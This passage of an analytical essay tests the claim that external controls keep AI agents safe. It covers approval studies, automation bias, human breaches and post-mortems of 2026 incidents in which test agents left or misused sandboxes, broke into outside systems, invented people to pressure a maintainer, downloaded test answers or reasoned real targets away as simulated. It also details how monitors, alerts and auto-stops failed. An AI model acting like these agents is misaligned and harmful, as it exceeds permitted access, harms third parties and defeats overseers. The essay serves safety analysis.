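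One group had to approve or refuse every action, and approved 40% of the unrequested ones. For a second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them.

A third group first wrote a rule for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and participants chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. This group ended up with less protection than either of the others, because most of their rules only postponed the decision.

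No real money or data was at risk, and some of these approvals were reasonable, since a traveler may welcome an offer of insurance. Yan also assigned some of the third group without randomization, to reach the number of participants needed. The study is better evidence about "ask" rules than about deliberate attacks. An "ask" rule is only as strict as the person who answers, and the office agent's supplier list depends on such a rule, because a manager approves or rejects each new name.

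### Supervising a machine that is usually right

Psychologists studied similar behavior in pilots and other operators long before AI agents existed. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed that research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Automation complacency means monitoring an automated task poorly while other work competes for the operator's attention. Automation bias means missing a problem because a decision aid did not flag it, or following the aid's bad advice.

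The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A company that relies on telling its managers to be careful will therefore probably not prevent these problems.

An experiment with coding agents found something similar, although it was not a replication of any particular older study. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

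Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have missed most of these failures. Those who found the defect had spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who did not. Advanced programmers did best, with a 57% success rate, but there were only seven of them. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

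Seeing the agent fail made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task the agent had done correctly came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit what one user told the researchers in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

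Feedback may help. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain part of the improvement. A manager who approves new suppliers gets hardly any feedback, because nearly every request is legitimate and a successful fraud may take months to discover. A company could plant some false requests and tell managers afterwards which ones they missed.

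Nobody in that experiment was trying to hide the defects from a particular reviewer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes other recent research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. It also cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out. Even an attentive user cannot prevent that, so the enforcement layer has to tie each approval to one specific action.

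### How hackers got into Twitter

Attacks by humans provide evidence about employees with real access, which the persuasion experiments do not. On 15 July 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk, several cryptocurrency companies and others, and used them to steal more than $118,000 in bitcoin from the public. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack*, the hackers were a 17-year-old and accomplices.

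The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates some of the cryptocurrency companies, investigated the Twitter hack and published a report that October. *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release* (Cooley, 2020) summarizes the findings. The hackers phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be colleagues and got login details from four of them. Twitter also required a second confirmation at login, meant to make a stolen password useless, but some of the employees supplied that too. The regulator found that Twitter's access controls, identity management and security monitoring were inadequate. The company had no chief information security officer at the time.

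Some employees found the calls suspicious and reported them to Twitter's internal fraud team, according to IT World Canada. The attack still succeeded because the hackers didn't need to fool everyone. The first account they entered lacked the tools to take over celebrities' accounts, so they then targeted employees who had those tools.

An attacker's chance of success rises with the number of people who have access. Suppose 20 managers can each add a supplier, and each has a 95% chance of seeing through a particular deception. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 see through it is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so an attacker who can approach all of them has about a 64% chance of fooling at least one. If only one manager can add suppliers, the attacker's chance is 5%.

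The 95% figure is hypothetical, and in practice an early report to the fraud team might warn the others. But the calculation suggests that a company gains more by reducing the number of people who can change a control than by making each of them slightly more careful. Better access controls at Twitter would have helped in the same way, because fewer employees would have had access that an attacker could use.

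### Taking people out of the loop

If people are this unreliable, one obvious reply is to stop asking them. Anthropic's experiment supports this for routine decisions. Its automated check, itself an AI model, judged the same dangerous commands as the testers did. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
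| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The check blocked 89% of the commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total only to 89.6%. For everyday coding, replacing the prompts looks like a clear improvement.

The check doesn't make dangerous actions impossible, though, since it let 116 clearly dangerous commands through. Apollo Research, a safety organization, tested it on attacks designed to find its weaknesses, and it missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. A fixed rule, such as the office agent's payment limit, has no comparable error rate if the code is right. But a fixed rule can replace human judgment only where somebody can state precisely what is allowed, and people are asked for approval mostly because nobody could write such a rule.

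Claude Code also goes back to asking the user if Anthropic's check blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session. The check should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, but a user can still leave the mode that uses the check or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That is probably sensible, because someone checking one important change has more time to think than someone answering the fiftieth prompt of the day, but it means the most dangerous decisions still depend on a person.

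Removing people from the controls can also cause harm, as the Warsaw accident showed. For example, a payment program that nobody can overrule cannot pay a firm that isn't on its list for an emergency repair.

### Requiring two people to agree

Another reply is a two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to approve a change before it takes effect. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this principle in 1975 because a single deception would then not be enough. In the example with a 5% chance of deceiving each manager, an attacker who must deceive two particular managers succeeds only 0.25% of the time if the managers' mistakes are independent.

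Requiring two approvals gives much weaker protection if any two of the 20 managers can give them. The chance that at least two of them fall for the deception is about 26%, compared with 64% when one approval is enough. The rule therefore works best when the company names the two people in advance, or picks the second at random after the first has approved.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. If both managers read the same convincing note, whatever misled the first may well mislead the second. The second may also assume that the first has checked properly. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams, so there is no reason to expect two people to be immune. In Anthropic's data, the second reviewer was also less useful where the first had failed. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that the automated check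 had missed.

None of the persuasion experiments described here tested whether an AI can win over two people who must both agree. Yudkowsky suggested a committee of gatekeepers as a future variant in 2002, but the published rules allow only one gatekeeper. The case for two-person rules against a persuasive AI is therefore mostly theoretical, though it is a good one if the two people rely on different evidence. For example, one manager could read the agent's note about a new supplier, while a second manager who hasn't seen the note confirms the supplier's identity and bank details by telephone.

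People still make some decisions under any of these arrangements. They write the rules, decide which emergencies justify an exception and install updates. They also have to respond to alarms, and in June 2026 an alert did not lead staff to stop a test of an AI system. Even if the company removes all 20 managers from decisions about suppliers, an administrator will still be able to edit the payment program, and the agent may be able to email that person.

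## Post-mortems of controls that failed

When a control fails badly enough, its owner usually has to explain publicly what went wrong. These post-mortems record what competent people wrongly believed about the control before it failed, and most of those beliefs match one of the four premises behind the strong claim.

### An update that passed its check

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a product that companies install on their computers to detect and block attacks. On Windows, part of Falcon runs inside the core of the operating system, where it can stop a malicious program before it does damage. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a routine update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update crashed millions of Windows devices, and Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of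 Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and healthcare services among those affected. Falcon itself caused the crashes, without any attacker or AI agent being involved.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how an update to its Falcon security software crashed Windows computers on 19 July 2024. Falcon receives new detection rules as data files, so that CrowdStrike can respond to new attacks without changing the program. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule defined with 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for five months because every test and every early rule had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts any value. One of the rules in the July update required a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

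A program called the Content Validator had checked the new rules before release and passed them because it relied on the definition file, which listed 21 fields. Smith's point about proofs applies here, since the validator had only compared two descriptions with each other. Proving that the validator followed the definition file would not have revealed the bug, but trying to prove that Falcon never reads past the end of its list would have. The accident is therefore partly an argument for verification, provided people verify the right component.

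CrowdStrike had other reasons to be confident. Falcon had passed Microsoft's certification tests, but only with the rule files that were current at the time. The company had stress-tested the new type of rule with a single sample and did not repeat the test for later rules of that type. It also did not release rules in stages, which would have limited the damage to the first group of customers. It now does, and it gives customers more control over when they receive new rules.

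CrowdStrike writes that this scenario is "now incapable of recurring". That is believable, because several of the fixes would each prevent it, but the claim covers only one mismatch in one file.

The four premises concern only what the AI does, so none of them covers the harm caused when a control stops everything by mistake. If a badly formatted supplier list crashed the payment program, the office agent couldn't do any harm with the company's money, but the company couldn't pay anyone either.

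### What OpenAI had assumed

During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models left an environment that the company had meant to isolate from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse if the models had broken into a hospital or a power grid.

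In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, adds that staff had "tested and validated" the sandbox. They presumably had, but the sandbox relied on other software with flaws that nobody at the company knew about, so the validation had not covered everything in the trusted base.

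The company also ran its models without the filters that restrict hacking in its public products, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. Running powerful models this way is reasonable only if the sandbox contains them, so the safety of the tests depended almost entirely on the company being right that it would.

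A public report had already given reason to doubt it. In April, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reported that a model told to try to leave a restricted environment had succeeded. The model and sandbox were another company's, but the escape showed that a boundary strong enough for one generation of models may not hold the next. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) quotes a related criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois. Alabi said OpenAI had relied on an assessment made at the start of a long test, when it should have made another each time the AI acquired a new capability.

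### Fifty-four days from first access to investigation

OpenAI's timeline shows that an agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May. An internal team noticed forbidden access before the end of the month. The team also noticed an agent using an improvised message board, although most of these agents were supposed to work separately.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced the alert to agents using the message board, and the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. Agents were online again by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's servers by 11 July.

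The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended access and 22 days after the alert in June. Hugging Face had meanwhile found the intrusion itself, reported it to the police and announced it publicly, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests on 20 July.

One team had seen the essential facts in May, so the activity did not go completely undetected for 54 days. But the leaders who handled the July outage had the authority to act, and OpenAI writes that they did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

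The on-call staff may have made a reasonable decision given what they knew. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so an alert about suspicious activity is easy to explain away. Psychologists have also found that other operators tend to discount alarms. A fair judgment of the decision would also require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

OpenAI's full technical report, as quoted by Axios, says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The shorter summary, published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could". The summary mentions what the team saw in May but not the June alert, so someone who read only the summary would not learn that staff had considered stopping the test and decided against it.

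External enforcement makes misbehavior impossible only if the control works, the policy is complete and nobody loosens either. An alarm would then have nothing to detect. A developer who depends on alarms has therefore accepted that the control may fail, so what matters is how quickly somebody will respond.

### Faster alerts and a stop that did not work

OpenAI paused much of its training. It is building more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls, designed so that one compromised component does not by itself give access to the internet. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. It has also clarified who must respond to a concern and who can stop a run.

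Of the changes, a time limit most directly addresses the June decision. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They now need a reason to let the activity continue, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop the test.

OpenAI also changed how it trains its models, so that they will stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. It would have had no reason to do this if it had believed that its enforcement layer made the AI's character irrelevant. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. Some agents that found the message board refused to take part in the intrusion, while others under the same outside controls joined in.

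The new controls soon failed. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that on 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged "a gap in our controls over network restrictions" and again stopped running its most capable models.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If this alert counted as one of the most severe, they exceeded the 30-minute limit by about two hours.

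Detection had improved from weeks to minutes, but the automatic stop was also a control, and people had relied on it to work.

### Test environments that were never closed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models reached the internet and then broke into the systems of three real organizations. The earliest break-in dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed theirs.

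These models reached the internet without having to break out of their test environment. Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, hosted the environment. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, it was connected to the internet, and neither company knew. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies, and when they found real ones, they mostly took them for part of the exercise.

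The three models behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected they were real but reasoned its way back to believing they were simulated, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. It first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both.

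In the later post, Anthropic also admits that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Its monitoring had focused on other uses of AI and mostly missed tests run by outside companies. Anthropic now asks these companies to verify the isolation before every test and to watch the runs as they happen. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions. If a model is told that it has no internet access and the connection turns out to be open, it has been misinformed and has no rule to follow. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still apply.

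Meta's case was similar. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reported the company's admission on 6 August, the day after it launched a coding agent. According to a Reuters story carried by thenews.pk, Irregular called the incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed and said no sandbox escape had occurred. Meta gave far less detail than Anthropic. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* notes that Meta did not name the company its model had broken into or identify the systems involved.

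OpenAI and Google also had incidents in tests run by Irregular, so four competing developers had relied on the same supplier. Safeguards at Anthropic and Meta, at least, failed for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. As evidence about isolation in general, those two cases are closer to one failure than to two.

The case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is less clear. In August a security firm, Frontier Security, announced that the model had left a test environment developed by the UK's AI Security Institute. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) attributes the finding to the testers, not to Moonshot. According to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the model went online and downloaded the answers to the test. It didn't attack anyone.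 *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether to blame the model or the configuration of the environment. The dispute hardly matters for the strong claim that external controls hold whatever the AI is like inside, because a control that works only if the model doesn't try to get out doesn't meet that standard.

### Access that was open on purpose

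The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had its own incident that same summer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The most serious was the attempt, mentioned earlier, to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

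AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems. The isolation did what its designers intended, but they had not foreseen what agents would do with internet access. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and writes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

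AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Unauthorized actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs were not independent, because one agent was responsible for much of the activity and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

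AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behavior began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. No harm is known to have resulted. AISI acknowledges that in several cases avoiding harm depended on attentive people, with no technical barrier in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### Which premise failed

| Case | What people wrongly believed | Premise of the strong claim |
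|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Falcon could safely load any rule that passed the validator | The control works as designed |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | The sandbox kept the models off the internet | The control works as designed |
| Anthropic and Meta, tests by Irregular, 2026 | The test environment had no internet connection | The control works as designed |
| Kimi K3, August 2026 | The model could not reach the answers from inside the test | The control works as designed, though the cause is disputed |
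| AISI, July 2026 | Agents would use the internet only for tools and information | The policy forbids every relevant harm |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | The improved sandbox was closed, and the run would stop itself after an alert | The control works as designed |

Almost all the failures concern the premise formal verification supports best. Most of these controls had not been proved, so defenders of proved controls could reasonably find this encouraging. But several failures were in complete mediation, the part of the premise that Moon and Varshney have to assume. Anthropic could not have learned from a flawless proof about the agent framework that somebody else's test environment was connected to the internet.

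### The reply that the safeguards were off

All three organizations that published detailed accounts point out that they were testing models without the protections customers get. Anthropic writes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. It also ran its automated reviewer on records of the incident, which flagged many of the dangerous actions.

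This is a good answer to the claim that an ordinary customer's office agent is likely to attack a stranger's servers. AISI similarly found no clear sign of such behavior outside testing. However, the companies' statements are about what would have happened, and the companies have products to sell. OpenAI also writes that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But by the time it reviewed the records with these monitors, it had improved them using its knowledge of the incident, so the comparison may make them look better than they are. An alert would also have helped only if the staff who received it had stopped the test, which they did not do in June.

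The reply is also inconsistent with the strong claim, because if safety in production depends on other layers, the boundary is not enough by itself. Those layers (instructions, filters and automated reviewers) mostly affect what a model tends to do, or catch some of what it tries. The tests combined capable models, weak restraints and a boundary that was supposed to hold anyway, which is closer than ordinary use to the situation the claim describes.

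OpenAI had relied on a boundary enforced from outside the model before the Hugging Face incident. Afterward, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argued that companies should rely on such a boundary rather than try to predict a model's behavior. The Alliance is right that nobody can list everything a model might try, but its advice works only if the boundary holds.

There is some evidence that better controls hold. Anthropic searched recent internal tests of unreleased models and found no case in which a model had broken through the company's own sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used several misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. The summer's incidents also don't refute Dalrymple's belief that engineers could build a container that would hold a superintelligence, because nobody was using that kind of container.

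### What incident reports leave out

The reports show how a control can fail, but not how often it does, because companies seldom write up the sandboxes that worked and don't publish every failure. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026), a running list of the 2026 incidents kept by the programmer Simon Willison, includes several that became public only because somebody else found them. Google knew in July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during tests in May, but confirmed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the model had done no harm and had stopped once it identified the companies as real. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages on public wikis and attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

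First counts of incidents tend to be too low. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach, and only a small number of cases in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials. By late September, according to Kahn, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Anthropic also added to its count later. 0dev's *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems* describes a case from January 2026, again in an outside company's test environment that was wrongly connected to the internet. The New York Times, which Willison quotes, reported that Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website.

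Anthropic began searching because OpenAI had published, and the cases it has disclosed since then go back to January. The cluster of reports in July and August therefore doesn't show that controls got worse that summer.

Nothing in the table involves someone persuaded to lift a control, or damage from actions that were each allowed. Their absence doesn't show that such cases are rare. A break-in sets off alarms and has a victim who may complain, but if the office agent spends a little too much on paper every week, no alarm sounds and nobody writes a post-mortem.

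Calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the occasions when a control could have failed. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, and AISI's ten in 122 to about one in 12. These rates can't be compared, because AISI gave its agents internet access in every run, while Anthropic counted all the runs in which access might have been possible and did not publish how many environments were open. Anthropic's rate would roughly equal AISI's if about 70 of its runs had an open connection, and would be much lower if several hundred did. OpenAI's summary does not give a total number of runs, and no one has published a count of the agents that work in similar sandboxes every day without incident.

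## How much confidence tests, proofs and layers can justify

A company can estimate its own control's failure rate from tests but not from incident reports, because in testing it knows how many times the control could have failed. A proof or a second safeguard can add confidence. The amount added is largely a matter of arithmetic, and the office agent's payment program is simple enough to show the calculation.

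### What ten thousand clean runs show

Suppose the company sends the payment program 10,000 test requests and it handles every one correctly. The program may still have a bug that affects a small share of requests, *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually report the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

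*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. For 10,000 runs, 3/*n* is 0.0003, or 300 failures per million runs. This is an upper bound, not a best guess, because a program with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test series.

The office agent makes up to 20 payments a day, or 7,300 a year, so the bound allows about two wrong payments a year. About 2.2 million clean runs would reduce that to one wrong payment a century, and a computer could probably finish them overnight. But if a vendor put the same program in front of a million agents that each made 100 requests a day, the bound from 2.2 million runs would still allow more than 130 failures a day.

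A run counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If the testers miss half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Failures are easy to miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan for break-ins during its cybersecurity tests missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and one of those transcripts contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

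### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Regulators want each critical system on a passenger aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this demand is not absurd. Even at that rate, a given system would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

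It is difficult to show that a system meets the requirement. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

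Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours require first observing a billion of them. Anyone who is confident after a much shorter test must have drawn most of that confidence from something other than the test, such as knowledge of how the engineers built the system.

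Butler and Finelli found one exception, which fits the payment program. A flight computer reads its sensors ten times a second, so testing can hardly go faster than real flight. But if a system receives only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the same requirement needs 1.32 years of testing instead of a million. Computers have also become much faster since then. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that very long simulated tests had become feasible. The main doubt is then about the test equipment, since a billion clean results mean little if the program that judges them is wrong.

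They also complained that people often credit them with proposing a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They had not proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

### When an adversary chooses the requests

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future requests will resemble the tests. Two million test payments without a restart would not reveal the bug that makes the payment program lose its daily count when it restarts. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

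A scheming agent breaks the assumption that requests in use will resemble the random test requests, because it chooses its own. Suppose that one request in a billion triggers a flaw. Ten thousand random tests have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one, and honest agents would almost never send one either. An agent that found the flaw by reading the code could send that request every time, making the failure rate 100% even though the tests had almost certainly found no failures.

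Hiring attackers helps, but *n* is then the number of attackers, not the number of requests they send. If 30 skilled people each spend a week attacking the payment program and all of them fail, the rule gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of similar attackers who would succeed. It gives no bound for a more capable AI released the following year, because that AI does not belong to the group the 30 attackers were drawn from.

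### Doubt about the argument itself

A proof covers every request, including the ones an adversary would choose. But a valid proof can still start from a false premise, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for that. They were concerned with disasters to which scientists assign tiny probabilities, such as a particle accelerator endangering humanity. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

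P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A risk calculation normally supplies only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose a developer has a proof that puts the yearly risk of serious harm at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that a premise is false, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

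or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the figure in the proof, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

| Risk if the proof's premises hold | Chance of a false premise | Risk if a premise is false | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Zero ("impossible") | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
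| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Replacing "one in a billion" with "impossible" makes no practical difference here. Making a false premise ten times less likely, an example from Ord and colleagues, cuts the risk tenfold. A developer with a strong theorem should therefore spend the next month checking its premises rather than strengthening the theorem.

The 1% is an illustration, but it isn't outlandish. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers escape retraction. In the audit of mathematical benchmarks described earlier, about 2.5% of the formal problems in the largest collection had a defect that a machine could certify. Neither figure measures how often verified controls fail. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011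 that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Audits such as the one by Fonseca and colleagues have since supplied some evidence, though only for a handful of systems.

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating separately how likely it is that the background theory is adequate, that the model of the particular case is adequate, and that the calculations are right. For a verified payment program, the calculation is the machine-checked proof. The theory includes the meaning of the programming language, and the model includes the assumption that the bank accepts orders through no other channel. If one is 99.99% sure of the calculation, 99.9% sure of the theory and 99% sure of the model, the chance that all three are right is about 98.9%. Nearly all the doubt comes from the model, so a better proof checker would hardly reduce it.

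Doubt about an argument can generally mean that the risk is lower than calculated as well as higher, but when the calculated risk is almost zero, it can't be much lower. Ord and colleagues accept that some doubt always remains because every argument might be flawed, but they argue that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces it. For the payment program, the company's nightly comparison with its bank statements could provide that second argument.

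### What a proof adds to a clean test record

Proofs, unlike tests, can provide evidence that a program has no faults at all, which Littlewood and Strigini (2011) distinguish from evidence that it fails rarely. Suppose the company is 99% sure, from a proof and an audit of its premises, that nothing can make the payment program exceed its daily limit. The chance that the program ever exceeds the limit is then at most 1%, whether it runs for a week or for fifty years.

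A failure rate is different because the risk of at least one failure grows with use. At one failure per million requests, that risk is about 1% after 10,000 requests and 63% after a million. A control that will handle a huge number of requests is therefore a good candidate for proof, provided the 99% confidence covers every premise, including complete mediation.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. Counting daily payments is probably such a problem now, though the entire work of an office agent is not.

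### Whether a proved control weakens as AI improves

Defenders of controls backed by proofs can also point out that a theorem proved today will still be true when AI is far more capable, while developers have to keep improving filters as attackers get cleverer.

This is correct about the theorem. In Ord and colleagues' formula, P(X | A) stays the same. So does the chance that a premise is false, as long as nobody changes the system or its surroundings. But a more capable agent is more likely to find a false premise and use it, so P(X | not A) rises. In the table, raising it from one in 1,000 to one in ten made the total risk a hundred times larger.

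Ordinary software contains many faults that have been harmless mainly because they are hard to trigger. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Random testing will almost never find a fault like that, but a capable agent that can read the code could find it and trigger it deliberately.

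In 2026, people using AI began to find old flaws quickly, even in proof checkers such as Rocq and Lean. Discoveries rose suddenly because people searched harder, not because programmers introduced more flaws that year.

Defenders can also search for flaws, and they can start before they put a control into service. A small trusted base contains a limited number of flaws, so a company that keeps searching the payment program with the best AI available might remove them all. It could not realistically do that for an entire operating system. Repairs also help only where somebody installs them. A proved control should therefore hold up better than a filter as AI improves, but its owner has to keep re-examining the proof's premises because earlier examinations become outdated.

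### Safeguards that fail together

A company that doubts one control can add another. Suppose the bank also caps the company's transfers at 10,000 euros a day, and the payment program and the cap each fail to stop a dangerous series of payments 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both controls fail for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of these series, or one in 10,000.

Suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, such as a manager who raises both limits after reading the agent's convincing note. That cause defeats both safeguards 0.1% of the time. Each also fails separately 0.9% of the time, and those failures coincide 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% of the time. In total, both safeguards fail about 0.108% of the time, or about once in 900.

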